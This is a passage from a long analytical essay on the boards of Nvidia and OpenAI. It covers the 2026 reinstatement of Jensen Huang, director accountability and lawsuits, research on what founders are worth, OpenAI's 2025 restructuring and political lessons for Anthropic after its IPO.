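Knowing whether the directors asked for the assurance before Vance approached them, or whether he offered it unasked, would settle much of this. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) says that officials spent the weekend strategizing and "offered assurances", which fits either version. Notes of Vance's conversations would show whether anyone brought up licenses or investigations. Board minutes tend to be brief and carefully worded, so testimony from the directors would be better, and Senator Ricketts has already called for subpoenas to get it. The most useful document might be the earliest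 draft of Monday's press release, because it would show whether someone at Nvidia had already written an announcement of Huang's return before the president joined the call.

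## Whether the directors could be held to account

Directors are accountable to the extent that someone can make them explain their decisions and face consequences for them. Nvidia's directors were formally far more accountable than OpenAI's. Nvidia's stockholders can vote directors out every year and sue them, whereas in 2023 only OpenAI's directors could vote on who sat on its board. Yet three of the four people who fired Altman lost their seats within five days, while Nvidia has announced no director departures.

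### To whom each board answered

OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a Delaware nonprofit and owed their duty to its mission, which was to benefit humanity. The for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement put that mission ahead of any obligation to make money and advised investors to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". The people the mission was meant to benefit had no way to hold the directors to account. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue directors who betrayed a charity's purpose, but they were very unlikely to sue over whether a chief executive had been candid. Some investors explored suing the board that weekend, but legal experts doubted they had a case.

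Nvidia's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, who can sue them. Winning is hard because under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed a decision served the company. A judge will consider whether the decision was good only if the stockholder first overcomes that presumption, for instance by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the outcome or barely looked at the facts. Without the rule, directors would avoid any risk that might look foolish in hindsight. The rule applies to choosing a chief executive, which is about as clear a business judgment as a board makes.

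Carelessness can defeat the presumption, but directors rarely have to pay damages for it. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The state legislature responded by letting companies excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and nearly every large company now does. To recover damages from directors, a stockholder generally has to show disloyalty or bad faith, such as knowingly acting against the company's interests.

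Directors also have a duty of oversight. They breach it only if they make no honest effort to set up a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. Judges have become more willing to hear such claims when the risk is central to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the suit.

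Export controls are arguably as central to Nvidia as safety is to Boeing. Nvidia's board had no committee dedicated to them until 17 November 2026, although other committees may have covered the subject. A suit over the directors' conduct in the years before the scandal could still have better prospects than one over their decision to rehire Huang.

### What happened to the directors

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on OpenAI's board over a decision that WilmerHale later found was within the directors' discretion. Employees, investors and Microsoft, to whom the directors owed no duty, forced them out. D'Angelo had voted the same way but kept his seat, so the departures did not match individual responsibility very closely. Toner and McCauley gave a public account in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and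 that governments should regulate AI companies.

Nvidia's directors were unanimous both times, and all of them kept their seats. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) say the reversal damages the board's credibility and casts doubt on its willingness to enforce the company's rules. Charles Elson, a governance expert formerly at the University of Delaware, called it "a total lack of backbone" in an interview for Bomey's *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (2026). Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who says he has never seen a weaker board, wants all the directors to resign. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins says stockholders should demand a new board.

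Much of the criticism concerns how long some directors have served. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School thinks eight years should be the limit, because directors lose their independence after that. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, give the background of the ten people who voted:

| Director | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
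| Harvey Jones (chair) | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capitalist, early investor in Nvidia |
| Mark Stevens | 1993 | Venture capitalist, early investor in Nvidia |
| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Former finance chief of Synopsys |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former marketing chief of the NFL |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm |
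| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor at Caltech |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former digital chief of Eli Lilly |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

Five of the ten directors have served longer than Kakabadse's limit, and on average they joined about 16 years ago. That may help explain why the board deferred to Huang for so long, but it doesn't explain the vote to reinstate him. Johnson, who had joined in July, voted the same way as directors who had known Huang for 33 years, and those directors had turned Huang down six days earlier.

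Other experts were more forgiving. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, told Kahn that Huang's continued absence would have hurt Nvidia more than his return. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, said boards can change their minds but that shareholders "will want to understand what changed". The directors have not met that modest request, and they also declined to comment to Huamani and Chan.

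The Harvard professor Jesse Fried defended the board partly by pointing to the market's reaction on the morning of Huang's return. By 7 December Nvidia's shares were trading at around $130, about 40% lower than before the first reports about Huang in October. This doesn't prove Fried wrong, since the shares might have been even lower without Huang, but it's a good reason not to judge a board by one morning's trading.

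The directors' next real test is the annual election in 2027. The New Indian Express reports that Lloyd Blankfein, the former head of Goldman Sachs, predicts the board may not last much longer. Many stockholders wanted Huang back, and some may vote against the directors for having let him go. If Jones did badly, the vote count would not show whether stockholders thought he gave in too easily or thought he should never have stood up to Huang.

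The board might change before then. On 30 November Semafor reported that the directors were considering adding or replacing members to answer the criticism, though they had started no formal process. The same day, a source told Reuters that the board was planning no sweeping changes "at this time". *黄仁勋“复仇”？* ("Jensen Huang's 'Revenge'?", 2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), relayed Semafor's report and noted that the board is short of technology executives and experienced chief executives, so there are innocent reasons to recruit. If directors do leave, it will matter who picks their replacements.

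Nvidia's directors have so far been held less accountable than OpenAI's. They have not properly explained why they took Huang back and have faced no formal consequences for it. OpenAI's directors did face consequences, but their case is also a poor model of accountability, because employees and a business partner punished them for a decision they had the power to make. Nvidia's stockholders can still hold its directors to account in 2027.

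### What the lawsuits can achieve

On 4 December, investor Rob Jennis sued in Delaware over the reinstatement. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026) quotes his complaint, in which he accuses the directors of taking Huang back before their own investigation was complete, on the endorsement of a president who "knew little" about the intelligence. It is a derivative suit, meaning Jennis is suing on Nvidia's behalf and any money would go to Nvidia.

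The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone. To sue without its approval, Jennis has to show that at least half the directors could not judge this claim impartially. The board has eleven members now that Huang is back, so he needs six. Huang is an obvious one, the four who joined in the 1990s would make five, and Neal, with his ties to Nvidia's law firm, would make six. Delaware courts don't treat long service or friendship alone as enough, and if Jennis fails to disqualify even one of these six, he would have to disqualify a newer director instead.

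Jennis argues in his complaint that each vote to reinstate Huang "confirms that the board acts at his direction". This is close to circular, since courts have long held that approving a decision doesn't by itself stop directors from judging it fairly. The board's refusal on 17 November also counts against his argument, because a board that acts at Huang's direction would have taken him back when he first asked.

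The complaint also alleges that the directors "knew" Trump's endorsement was no substitute for an investigation. This matters because directors can be made to pay damages for knowing misconduct, but usually not for acting hastily. Proving what they knew would require board minutes, messages or testimony.

Damages are another difficulty. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, Jennis suggests counting the $290 billion in share buybacks that the directors approved last year. He argues that the share price was too high at the time because Huang was concealing his relationship with Alice Huang. But any such loss came from the concealment, not the decision to rehire him, so it supports a claim against Huang better than one against the other directors.

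Other stockholders had sued before Huang returned. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) describes a derivative complaint filed on 18 November in a California federal court, which alleges that Huang, Kress and current and former directors misled stockholders about Megaspeed. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports a California suit, possibly the same one, that accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags. No court has ruled on these allegations.

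Investors have also brought class actions, which could cost Nvidia more. But in a typical class action the company and its insurers pay, so current stockholders bear much of the cost of compensating those who bought at the wrong time. Directors very rarely pay anything themselves. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that outside directors of American public companies had paid in only 13 cases in 25 years.

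The suits may do more to make the directors explain themselves. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes, and if a case gets past the early stages, their lawyers can obtain emails and sworn testimony. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants the directors to testify publicly before Congress, which would be quicker.

Nvidia's accounts have meanwhile become a more serious matter for the directors. On 4 December, the deadline for its quarterly report, the company said the report would be late because of material weaknesses in its internal controls. A material weakness is a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts. It doesn't mean the accounts contain one, but suspicions about them are harder to dismiss than they were in November. The audit committee oversees those controls, and Jones was on it when he became chair, according to *엔비디아, 젠슨 황 퇴임에 창사 이래 첫 이사회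 의장 선임* (정, 2026).

### The new checks on Huang

The board can say in its defense that it met Huang several times before deciding, that independent directors are still investigating, and that it has strengthened oversight of exports. Jones called Huang's return "in the best interests of our stockholders, employees, partners and customers". The value of these measures depends largely on how much of them Huang can control.

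The investigators can read company records and interview staff, but they can't compel Alice Huang or Megaspeed's customers to talk, and they have no right to see what American intelligence agencies know. Their job became harder on 23 November, because employees may be less willing to speak freely about their boss than about a former chief executive. They report to independent directors, who can recommend discipline but don't have to publish anything. OpenAI's directors released only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and Nvidia's could do the same.

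Johnson chairs the new National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, with Neal and Dabiri as members. According to Nvidia, the committee will meet at least four times a year, sometimes without managers present, and hire outside experts. It will need those experts because its members spent their main careers in banking, law and fluid mechanics.

Nvidia's security and trade compliance teams report directly to this committee, so they can warn the directors about something Huang would rather not disclose. On daily operations, though, they were to report to Kress as interim chief executive, and Huang is now chief executive again. The committee meets quarterly, so it can question a pattern of sales but can't watch every shipment.

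The board weakened another check within a week of announcing it. On 23 November it said a new chief compliance officer would report to its Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. By 30 November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), the officer was to report to Huang and the board, and a new chief security officer and a new head of intelligence and national security were to report to Huang. Nvidia did not answer a request to explain the change.

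Adrian Balfour, who chairs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it is quite normal for compliance officers to report to both the board and the chief executive. He said it matters more who can hire and fire them and set their pay. If the directors decide those things, the officer can bring them bad news about Huang, but if Huang decides them, the officer would be policing the man who sets his or her salary. Most companies can live with that arrangement, but it is harder to accept at one that is investigating its chief executive.

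Having a chair may turn out to be the most useful change. Patience notes that Huang set the board's agendas himself until November. Jones can now put export controls or succession on the agenda whether or not Huang wants to discuss them. The Columbia professor Eric Talley thinks the directors could keep Huang on a much "shorter leash" than before, provided they keep their seats in the 2027 vote.

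A board can also cut a chief executive's pay or insist on approving large deals, but its last resort is dismissal. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown, asks what constraints the directors can still put on Huang "if he can get away with this". They could start by preparing a successor, since without one they would face much the same choice next time.

### Do AI companies have weak boards?

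OpenAI and Nvidia are poor evidence for a general claim, because commentators picked them for the drama. The comparison leaves out boards that quietly and permanently replace their chief executives. Commentators rarely mention Builder.ai, for example, a London startup that sold AI-assisted app development. It replaced its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, as chief executive in early 2025. He did not get the job back, and the company collapsed a few months later.

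The selection also leaves out even weaker boards. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent. Directors at those companies can't defy the controlling shareholders for long, so they are unlikely to attempt a dismissal that is later reversed. A list of reversals therefore omits these boards, and AI companies' boards could be weaker on average than the two famous cases suggest.

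The two boards were also "weak" in different ways. OpenAI's independent directors gathered evidence against Altman and acted on it, but they lacked the preparation and allies to uphold their decision. Nvidia's directors should have challenged Huang years before the crisis. They had gone 33 years without a chair and, according to Ford, had no succession plan when the crisis came.

The two companies also differ in legal form, as do other AI companies. Microsoft has dispersed stockholders and a hired chief executive, while Anthropic has a trust that chooses some of its directors. A fair test would list AI companies above a certain size, record who elects each board, and count the outcomes when a chief executive got into serious trouble. It would then do the same for companies of similar age and ownership outside AI. Kakabadse says American tech bosses commonly fill their boards with allies,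 so the difference between the two groups might well be small.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI improved some of its governance soon after Altman's return. In March 2024 it added three experienced outside directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. In December 2024 it proposed a much bigger restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

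On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general required those directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also stop the release of a model.

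This settles some of what was unclear in 2023. The company's directors know when they must put the mission first, and the attorneys general have a defined right to advance notice of important changes in governance. The larger board is also a reasonable remedy if the trouble in 2023 was that a small board acted hastily and without experienced advice.

It does much less to reduce the pressure that brought Altman back. Employees can still threaten to leave, many rivals would hire them, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The foundation also has more to lose than the old nonprofit did. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and pays for its charitable work, so even a director who cares only about the mission has to think hard before doing something that might make the share price collapse.

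The foundation also has little independence from the company. When the restructuring took effect, the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the foundation's board. Delaware required a second foundation-only director within a year. Most of the people who can remove the company's directors are therefore those directors themselves, and they still choose their own successors.

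The restructuring gave investors more legal power than they had in 2023. Under Delaware law, stockholders who together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to weigh. Microsoft could sue alone. The people the mission is meant to benefit have no such right and still depend on two attorneys general to act for them.

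## Founder worship and the evidence on what founders are worth

Relying heavily on one person can be sensible. A patient who needs a rare operation wants the surgeon who has done it two hundred times, and he is right to worry if she leaves the hospital. He is wrong if he thinks she is better than her results show, or if he wants the hospital to excuse her when she breaks its rules. People in a founder cult of personality make both mistakes. They believe the founder is harder to replace than the evidence shows, and so they excuse him from rules that bind everyone else.

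People can make one mistake without the other. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, Patel and colleagues (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that "Nvidia doesn't function without Jensen". That is about as highly as anyone can rate a chief executive, yet the same article called the problem with his conduct real. A fund manager might make neither mistake and still want Huang back because she owns Nvidia shares. Many of the campaign's leaders had a similar stake in the AI boom, so the campaign's size is a poor measure of devotion to Huang.

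The way supporters argue is a more useful sign of whether they rely on a founder or worship him. Someone who relies on a capable leader can usually describe what he does in enough detail for a listener to ask who else could do it and how long they would take to learn. She can also name misconduct that would disqualify him, and she wants the company to train a successor because the dependence worries her. A devotee is more likely to praise the founder's genius, dismiss any fault as small beside his achievements, and take offense at talk of succession.

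### How supporters and critics talked about Huang

The Week's *Founder mode* (2026) describes a growing "dogma" in Silicon Valley that certain founders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, have "a unique power to create value". The Irish Times called this belief a myth in its headline and said Huang's return showed that it endures. Brodicky mocked AI bosses who are celebrated after a firing. Olson at first welcomed Huang's exit as a sign that accountability was finally reaching the industry's leaders, but that hope lasted about a week. Anderson was the bluntest critic, writing in a personal blog post, *Too Important to Fire* (2026), that once Silicon Valley decides a founder is indispensable, accountability becomes "somebody else's problem".

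Most of these critics assume the cult exists, but Primack at least gives a testable description of it. He writes that people in Silicon Valley regard a founder's faults as trivial compared with his achievements. Many founders and investors also see themselves in Huang, so they take attacks on him personally.

Some of Huang's supporters treated his departure as a disaster. Casemore (2026), in *What to Make of Jensen Huang's Downfall*, quotes reactions collected by Bloomberg. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote of a "dark, dark day" and a horrible decision for the United States and the Western world. Raj Gokal, who co-founded a blockchain company, called it "a generational fumble". When Huang came back, the podcast host Jason Calacanis wrote that "GPU Jesus has risen", and staff chanted Huang's name and crowded around him, according to AFP's *Nvidia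 staff chant, holler and hug at Huang's triumphant return* (2026). Even before the scandal, hundreds of people waited in the heat outside restaurants in Taipei because of a rumor that he would be dining there, according to Chitnis's *How Jensen Huang became AI's Taylor Swift*.

Much of this is weak evidence of a cult. Constantin rightly lists Calacanis's post among the jokes. People who wait outside a restaurant to see a celebrity may have no opinion on whether he should obey his company's code of conduct. Casado's and Gokal's remarks are slightly stronger evidence, because both men judged the board's decision without naming anything that Huang does. But they were reacting to breaking news on social media, where few people list a chief executive's skills.

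Musk compared Huang's exit to dropping Michael Jordan, a claim about performance that can be checked against the Chicago Bulls' record. After Jordan left in 1993 to try baseball, the Bulls were still very good, winning 55 games the next season compared with 57 the season before, but they did not win another championship until he was back.

Hardly any prominent supporter said that no misconduct could disqualify Huang. The "Stand With Jensen" letter asked for his return unless the board could show that his departure was in Nvidia's interests, and Kalanick argued only that Huang's errors were not serious enough to disqualify him. Both positions allow for disqualifying misconduct but leave it undefined, which makes the limit easy to move later. President Trump came closer to founder worship when he said that Huang had chips in his brain that nobody else knew about. Because nobody can check that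 claim, no successor could meet the standard it sets.

A fairly simple way to test whether Nvidia shielded Huang from its ordinary rules is to ask if it would have taken back a vice president within two weeks after the same breach of its code and the same public complaint from the chair about a lack of candor. Huang told employees that the company weighs the circumstances of every breach, so its records should contain comparable cases. If Nvidia has let other people return in similar circumstances, the charge of special treatment is much weaker, but if it has always dismissed them for good, the directors made an exception for the founder, whatever their reasons.

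### The jobs that Huang did

The better arguments that Huang was irreplaceable rest on the specific jobs he did. Parekh wrote that Nvidia had lost its chief salesman, chief dealmaker and chief diplomat "all in one man", and elsewhere that Huang was also the industry's banker and the leading American champion of open-weight models. A reader can go through such a list and ask who else could do each job.

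Huang's dealings with suppliers look the hardest to replace. Memory makers won't build factories unless they expect data centers to need the output, and data center builders won't commit unless they expect enough chips. All of them would gain by expanding together, but each has a reason to wait for the others. Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, calls Huang "a one-person coordination function" for this problem. Thompson writes that Huang ate and drank with reluctant suppliers across Asia, convinced them that the AI boom was real, and secured most of their output for Nvidia. A new chief executive could offer suppliers the same prices but would not have Huang's history with them.

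However, Nvidia would not have lost that supply overnight. Parekh puts its existing supply commitments at $279 billion, which suggests that much of the supply is under written contract, despite what Musk said about handshakes. Those contracts bind suppliers regardless of who runs Nvidia. The damage would more likely have come in the next round of negotiations, so a successor would have had some time to meet the suppliers.

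Someone other than Huang might handle financing better. Under him, Nvidia invested in its own customers and guaranteed their obligations, especially those of the "neoclouds", young companies that rent out AI computing power. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Parekh, Nvidia's gross guarantees rose from $184 billion to $530 billion in a single quarter. The Information reported that Kress, as finance chief, had pushed back on a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, which Nvidia then cut in two. Parekh expected new deals under her to be slower and smaller, which would have hurt the neoclouds but might have reassured Nvidia's stockholders.

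Parekh also cites a neocloud executive who told The Information that, with Huang gone, their company was considering chips from Google and AMD, which it had avoided for fear of offending him. If many customers felt that way, some of Huang's value to Nvidia came from their fear of him. Stockholders would have lost that value under any successor, but it has little to do with Huang's skill.

Both sides cite Huang's 60 or so direct reports. Primack writes that people outside Silicon Valley say one of the 60 could surely take over. Patel and colleagues argue instead that Nvidia has few executives ready to replace him, because Huang makes all the big decisions and discourages his lieutenants from seeking attention. The two candidates they name are Ian Buck, who created the software platform CUDA and runs the data center business, and Jonah Alben, who oversees chip design. They doubt that either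 could run the whole company, and quote an executive who said earlier in the year that Buck "would rather die than succeed Jensen".

SemiAnalysis has unusually good sources inside Nvidia, and its article makes the best case for Huang. But it mostly shows that nobody could take over his job as he designed it. A board could divide the job, giving Alben the hardware, Buck the data center business and someone else the suppliers, under a chief executive who did less than Huang. The article also cites Huang's view that direct reports at that level need the least management, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that few of them can do things without him.

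The case for Huang is weakest on diplomacy. Thompson, who admires him, thinks the real cause of his downfall was political. Washington had come to see Nvidia as something like a defense contractor, and Huang fought the export controls and followed only the letter of them. The White House's later efforts on his behalf show that he had at least one very helpful ally there. Even so, a full estimate of his value has to subtract the cost of the investigations Nvidia now faces.

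Thompson also thinks Nvidia's high margins were in doubt before any of this. Most developers now build on AI models and never work with CUDA directly, the models are getting good enough to rewrite software that once tied customers to Nvidia, and Anthropic has learned to run its models on Amazon's and Google's chips too. Keeping Huang would not have solved those problems.

Patience went further and wrote that Nvidia and the rest of the industry may be better off "shedding the leather", a reference to Huang's trademark black jacket. The same newsletter contains some evidence for this. Nvidia had just written down its private investments by $1.8 billion, which Patience calls a reminder that investing in one's own customers has risks as well as benefits. Nvidia also reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Huang was still in charge that quarter, but a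 successor would have taken over a company in excellent commercial health.

A company can prepare for the loss of even a famous founder. Azhar (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom*, contrasts Nvidia with Apple in 2011, when Steve Jobs left a well-briefed successor and a management team that customers and investors already knew. The successor, Tim Cook, had stood in for Jobs during earlier medical leaves. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026), in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*, called life after Huang "the defining test of a great company". It is a good test, but Nvidia's directors had not prepared for it, and they brought Huang back in less than two weeks.

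### What research says about founders and returning chiefs

To measure what chief executives are worth, researchers study what happens to companies when events unrelated to the business, mainly death and illness, take their chief executives away. They rely on these events because they can't run the ideal experiment, which would remove chief executives at random.

W. Bruce Johnson and colleagues studied 53 sudden executive deaths in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985). On average, share prices fell when the executive had been a hired manager but rose when he had founded the company. One explanation is that founders often stay too long and are hard to remove, so investors see a chance for change. Timothy Quigley and colleagues looked at 240 unexpected deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009 in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing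 Impact of CEOs* (2017). Share-price reactions in both directions grew markedly over that period. Investors have come to think that chief executives have a larger effect on their companies, whether good or bad.

Nvidia's shares fell when Huang left, so its investors evidently did not think he was a founder who had stayed too long. But the comparison with deaths is limited, because investors could hope that Huang would be reinstated. These studies also measure what investors expected in the first few days, which may have been wrong.

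*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, 2013) tracked companies in Norway after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs. The companies suffered large and lasting losses compared with similar ones whose founders lived. This is strong evidence that founders can matter a great deal, but mostly in companies far smaller than Nvidia, which has 42,000 employees. In a small company, the founder may be the main salesman and the only person who knows the customers.

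*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, is the closest match for an absence lasting only days. It uses Danish hospital records to compare companies' results in years when the chief executive was hospitalized with their results in other years. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was away, while similar absences by other senior executives had no such effect. The declines were larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and both descriptions fit Nvidia and OpenAI.

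However, the Danish companies were far smaller than Nvidia, and a sick chief executive keeps his job. Colleagues expect him back, can often phone him, and put off decisions until he returns. Huang had formally left, and within a week the board said he would not return. His absence could have been more disruptive than a hospital stay because nobody knew who would be in charge the next year. It could also have been less disruptive, because Kress had full authority to make decisions. The study supports the conclusion that a chief executive's absence can hurt a company within weeks, but it gives no reason to think that the harm to Nvidia would have been permanent.

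Studies of founder-led companies cover much longer periods, and they disagree. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach's *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) found that founders ran 11% of the largest American public companies. Equal investments in these founder-led companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after adjusting for differences in industry, company and executive. Noam Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examined 6,130 American startups, whose founders could keep control of the top job, the board, or both. Each additional degree of control went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower.

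The two results are less contradictory than they look. By the time a company is large and listed, investors have had many chances to remove a bad founder, so those who remain, including Huang, are a select group. The startups Wasserman studied still include many founders who will prove unsuited to the job. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since the founders of promising startups may give up control because investors offer them the most money for it.

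*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, 2018) found that replacing a founder improved a startup's performance. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder did worse than others, but startups in trouble are also more likely to replace one. A company that struggled after its founder left may therefore have been struggling already. To account for this, the paper used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any particular startup.

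The usual source on returning chief executives, whom these studies don't cover, is *Boomerang CEOs* (2020), by Christopher Bingham and colleagues in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They compared 167 returning chief executives with more than 6,000 others at S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017. The shares of companies with a returning chief did 10.1% worse a year. The researchers attribute this to the business changing while the former chief is away, so that he comes back with methods that suited the old conditions.

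That finding barely applies to Huang or Altman. Huang was away for less than two weeks, too short a time for the chip business to become unfamiliar to him. Companies also tend to recall a former chief when they are in trouble, so some of the poor performance may have been coming anyway, whereas Nvidia's and OpenAI's businesses were both booming. The study is still useful as evidence that Jobs's return was not typical. Kommersant's *Искусство возвращаться* ("The Art of Returning", 2026) puts Jobs first among its famous returns, followed by William Durant, the founder of General Motors. Durant lost control to bankers in 1910, won it back in 1916 and was out again by the end of 1920.

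### Altman's record since 2023

Altman's return can be judged on three years of results. In late 2023, investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. By October 2025, the company was worth $500 billion and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. This growth challenges the view of directors who thought OpenAI could do without him.

But AI companies in general rose sharply in value. Anthropic, which Altman has never managed, was worth a small fraction of OpenAI in 2023. In November 2026 it marketed its shares at prices that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Patience. Nobody can therefore credit Altman with all of OpenAI's increase, though he may have contributed a lot, since he did as much as anyone to start the boom. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have done under another capable chief executive.

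Altman is clearly good at raising money, a valuable skill, but he also needed technology to show investors. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine, draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, to describe how he won Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019. Altman began courting Nadella in 2018, and several Microsoft executives were willing to invest, but OpenAI's game-playing programs and robotic hand did not impress Bill Gates. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and grasp scientific concepts. OpenAI's researchers set out to train a larger language model partly to win him over.

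According to the book, some members of a team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought the deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. If so, the deal gave colleagues an early reason to doubt his candor, even though it is also the best demonstration of his value.

OpenAI's growth can't settle the argument over Altman's firing. The directors could have been right to doubt his candor even though he went on to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. His success is evidence that losing him would have hurt OpenAI, and perhaps that firing him was unwise. Whether he told the truth about safety reviews has to be judged from documents and testimony from the time, not from the company's later valuation.

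There was less founder worship at OpenAI than the speed of Altman's return suggests. The slogan employees posted that weekend, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", wasn't about him in particular. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, was the first to sign the letter demanding his return, according to the Chinese article. Sutskever signed it too. Neither can have thought him above criticism. Like many of their colleagues, they wanted him back because they feared the company would collapse without him.

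## The lessons drawn for Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public while Huang was out of his job. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ran research at OpenAI until 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues. The seven founded Anthropic in 2021 and have stayed together since.

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The next day the shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*,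 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

The shares lost that gain within a week. On Wednesday 25 November they opened at $78, 6% below the offer price and 30% below the first trade, before recovering to $82.79 in the evening, according to 24/7 Wall St. Some of those who lost money were small investors, for whom Anthropic had set aside up to a fifth of the offering (Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

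### Olson's argument

Olson thinks Huang's return is bad news for Anthropic. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Huang made a friend of President Trump, and the friendship paid off when he needed his job back.
2. Amodei has taken the opposite side from Huang on open-weight models, on chip exports to China and in his dealings with the White House.
3. Anthropic is now a listed company and owes a duty to its shareholders.
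4. So it may have to soften its approach to Washington.

She qualifies the last step with "perhaps". The lesson is about politics and does not depend on who elects Anthropic's directors or whether they could dismiss Amodei, although the column opens with two boards that lost their credibility.

The claim about Huang is mostly sound, since Trump did press Nvidia's directors to take him back. Olson also describes how Huang courted Trump, once putting him on speakerphone during a conference and adopting the word "superintelligence" as soon as Trump said he preferred it to AI. But the friendship solved a problem that Amodei doesn't have, and it helped Huang much more than Nvidia's stockholders, whose shares were still down about 40% in early December. It also didn't stop the Justice Department from subpoenaing the company. Olson adds that loyalty is rewarded "at least while he clings on to power",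 and a friendship with one president becomes less useful as his term runs out.

Olson is also right that Amodei and Huang disagree. Amodei argues that open-weight models invite misuse because nobody can monitor or control them after release, and he wants stricter export bans so that Chinese companies can't easily catch up. Huang supports open-weight models and says that selling advanced chips to China keeps Beijing dependent on American technology. Olson notes that each man's position suits his company. Nvidia could sell chips to many of Anthropic's rivals, while Anthropic has to persuade customers that Claude is worth paying a lot more for.

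That observation weakens her advice. If Anthropic dropped its objections to open-weight models and chip exports, it would help its competitors, and stockholders could fairly complain about that too. It would give up less by improving its relationship with the White House.

That relationship has hurt Anthropic. The company fought the Pentagon over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted it, and Trump called its bosses "leftwing nut jobs". Olson warns that Trump could restrict foreign access to American models. According to Patience, Washington had already switched off Anthropic's top models for foreign users about five months before the listing. That shutdown supports Olson's advice better than anything that happened at Nvidia, because it shows what an unfriendly government can do to Anthropic's sales.

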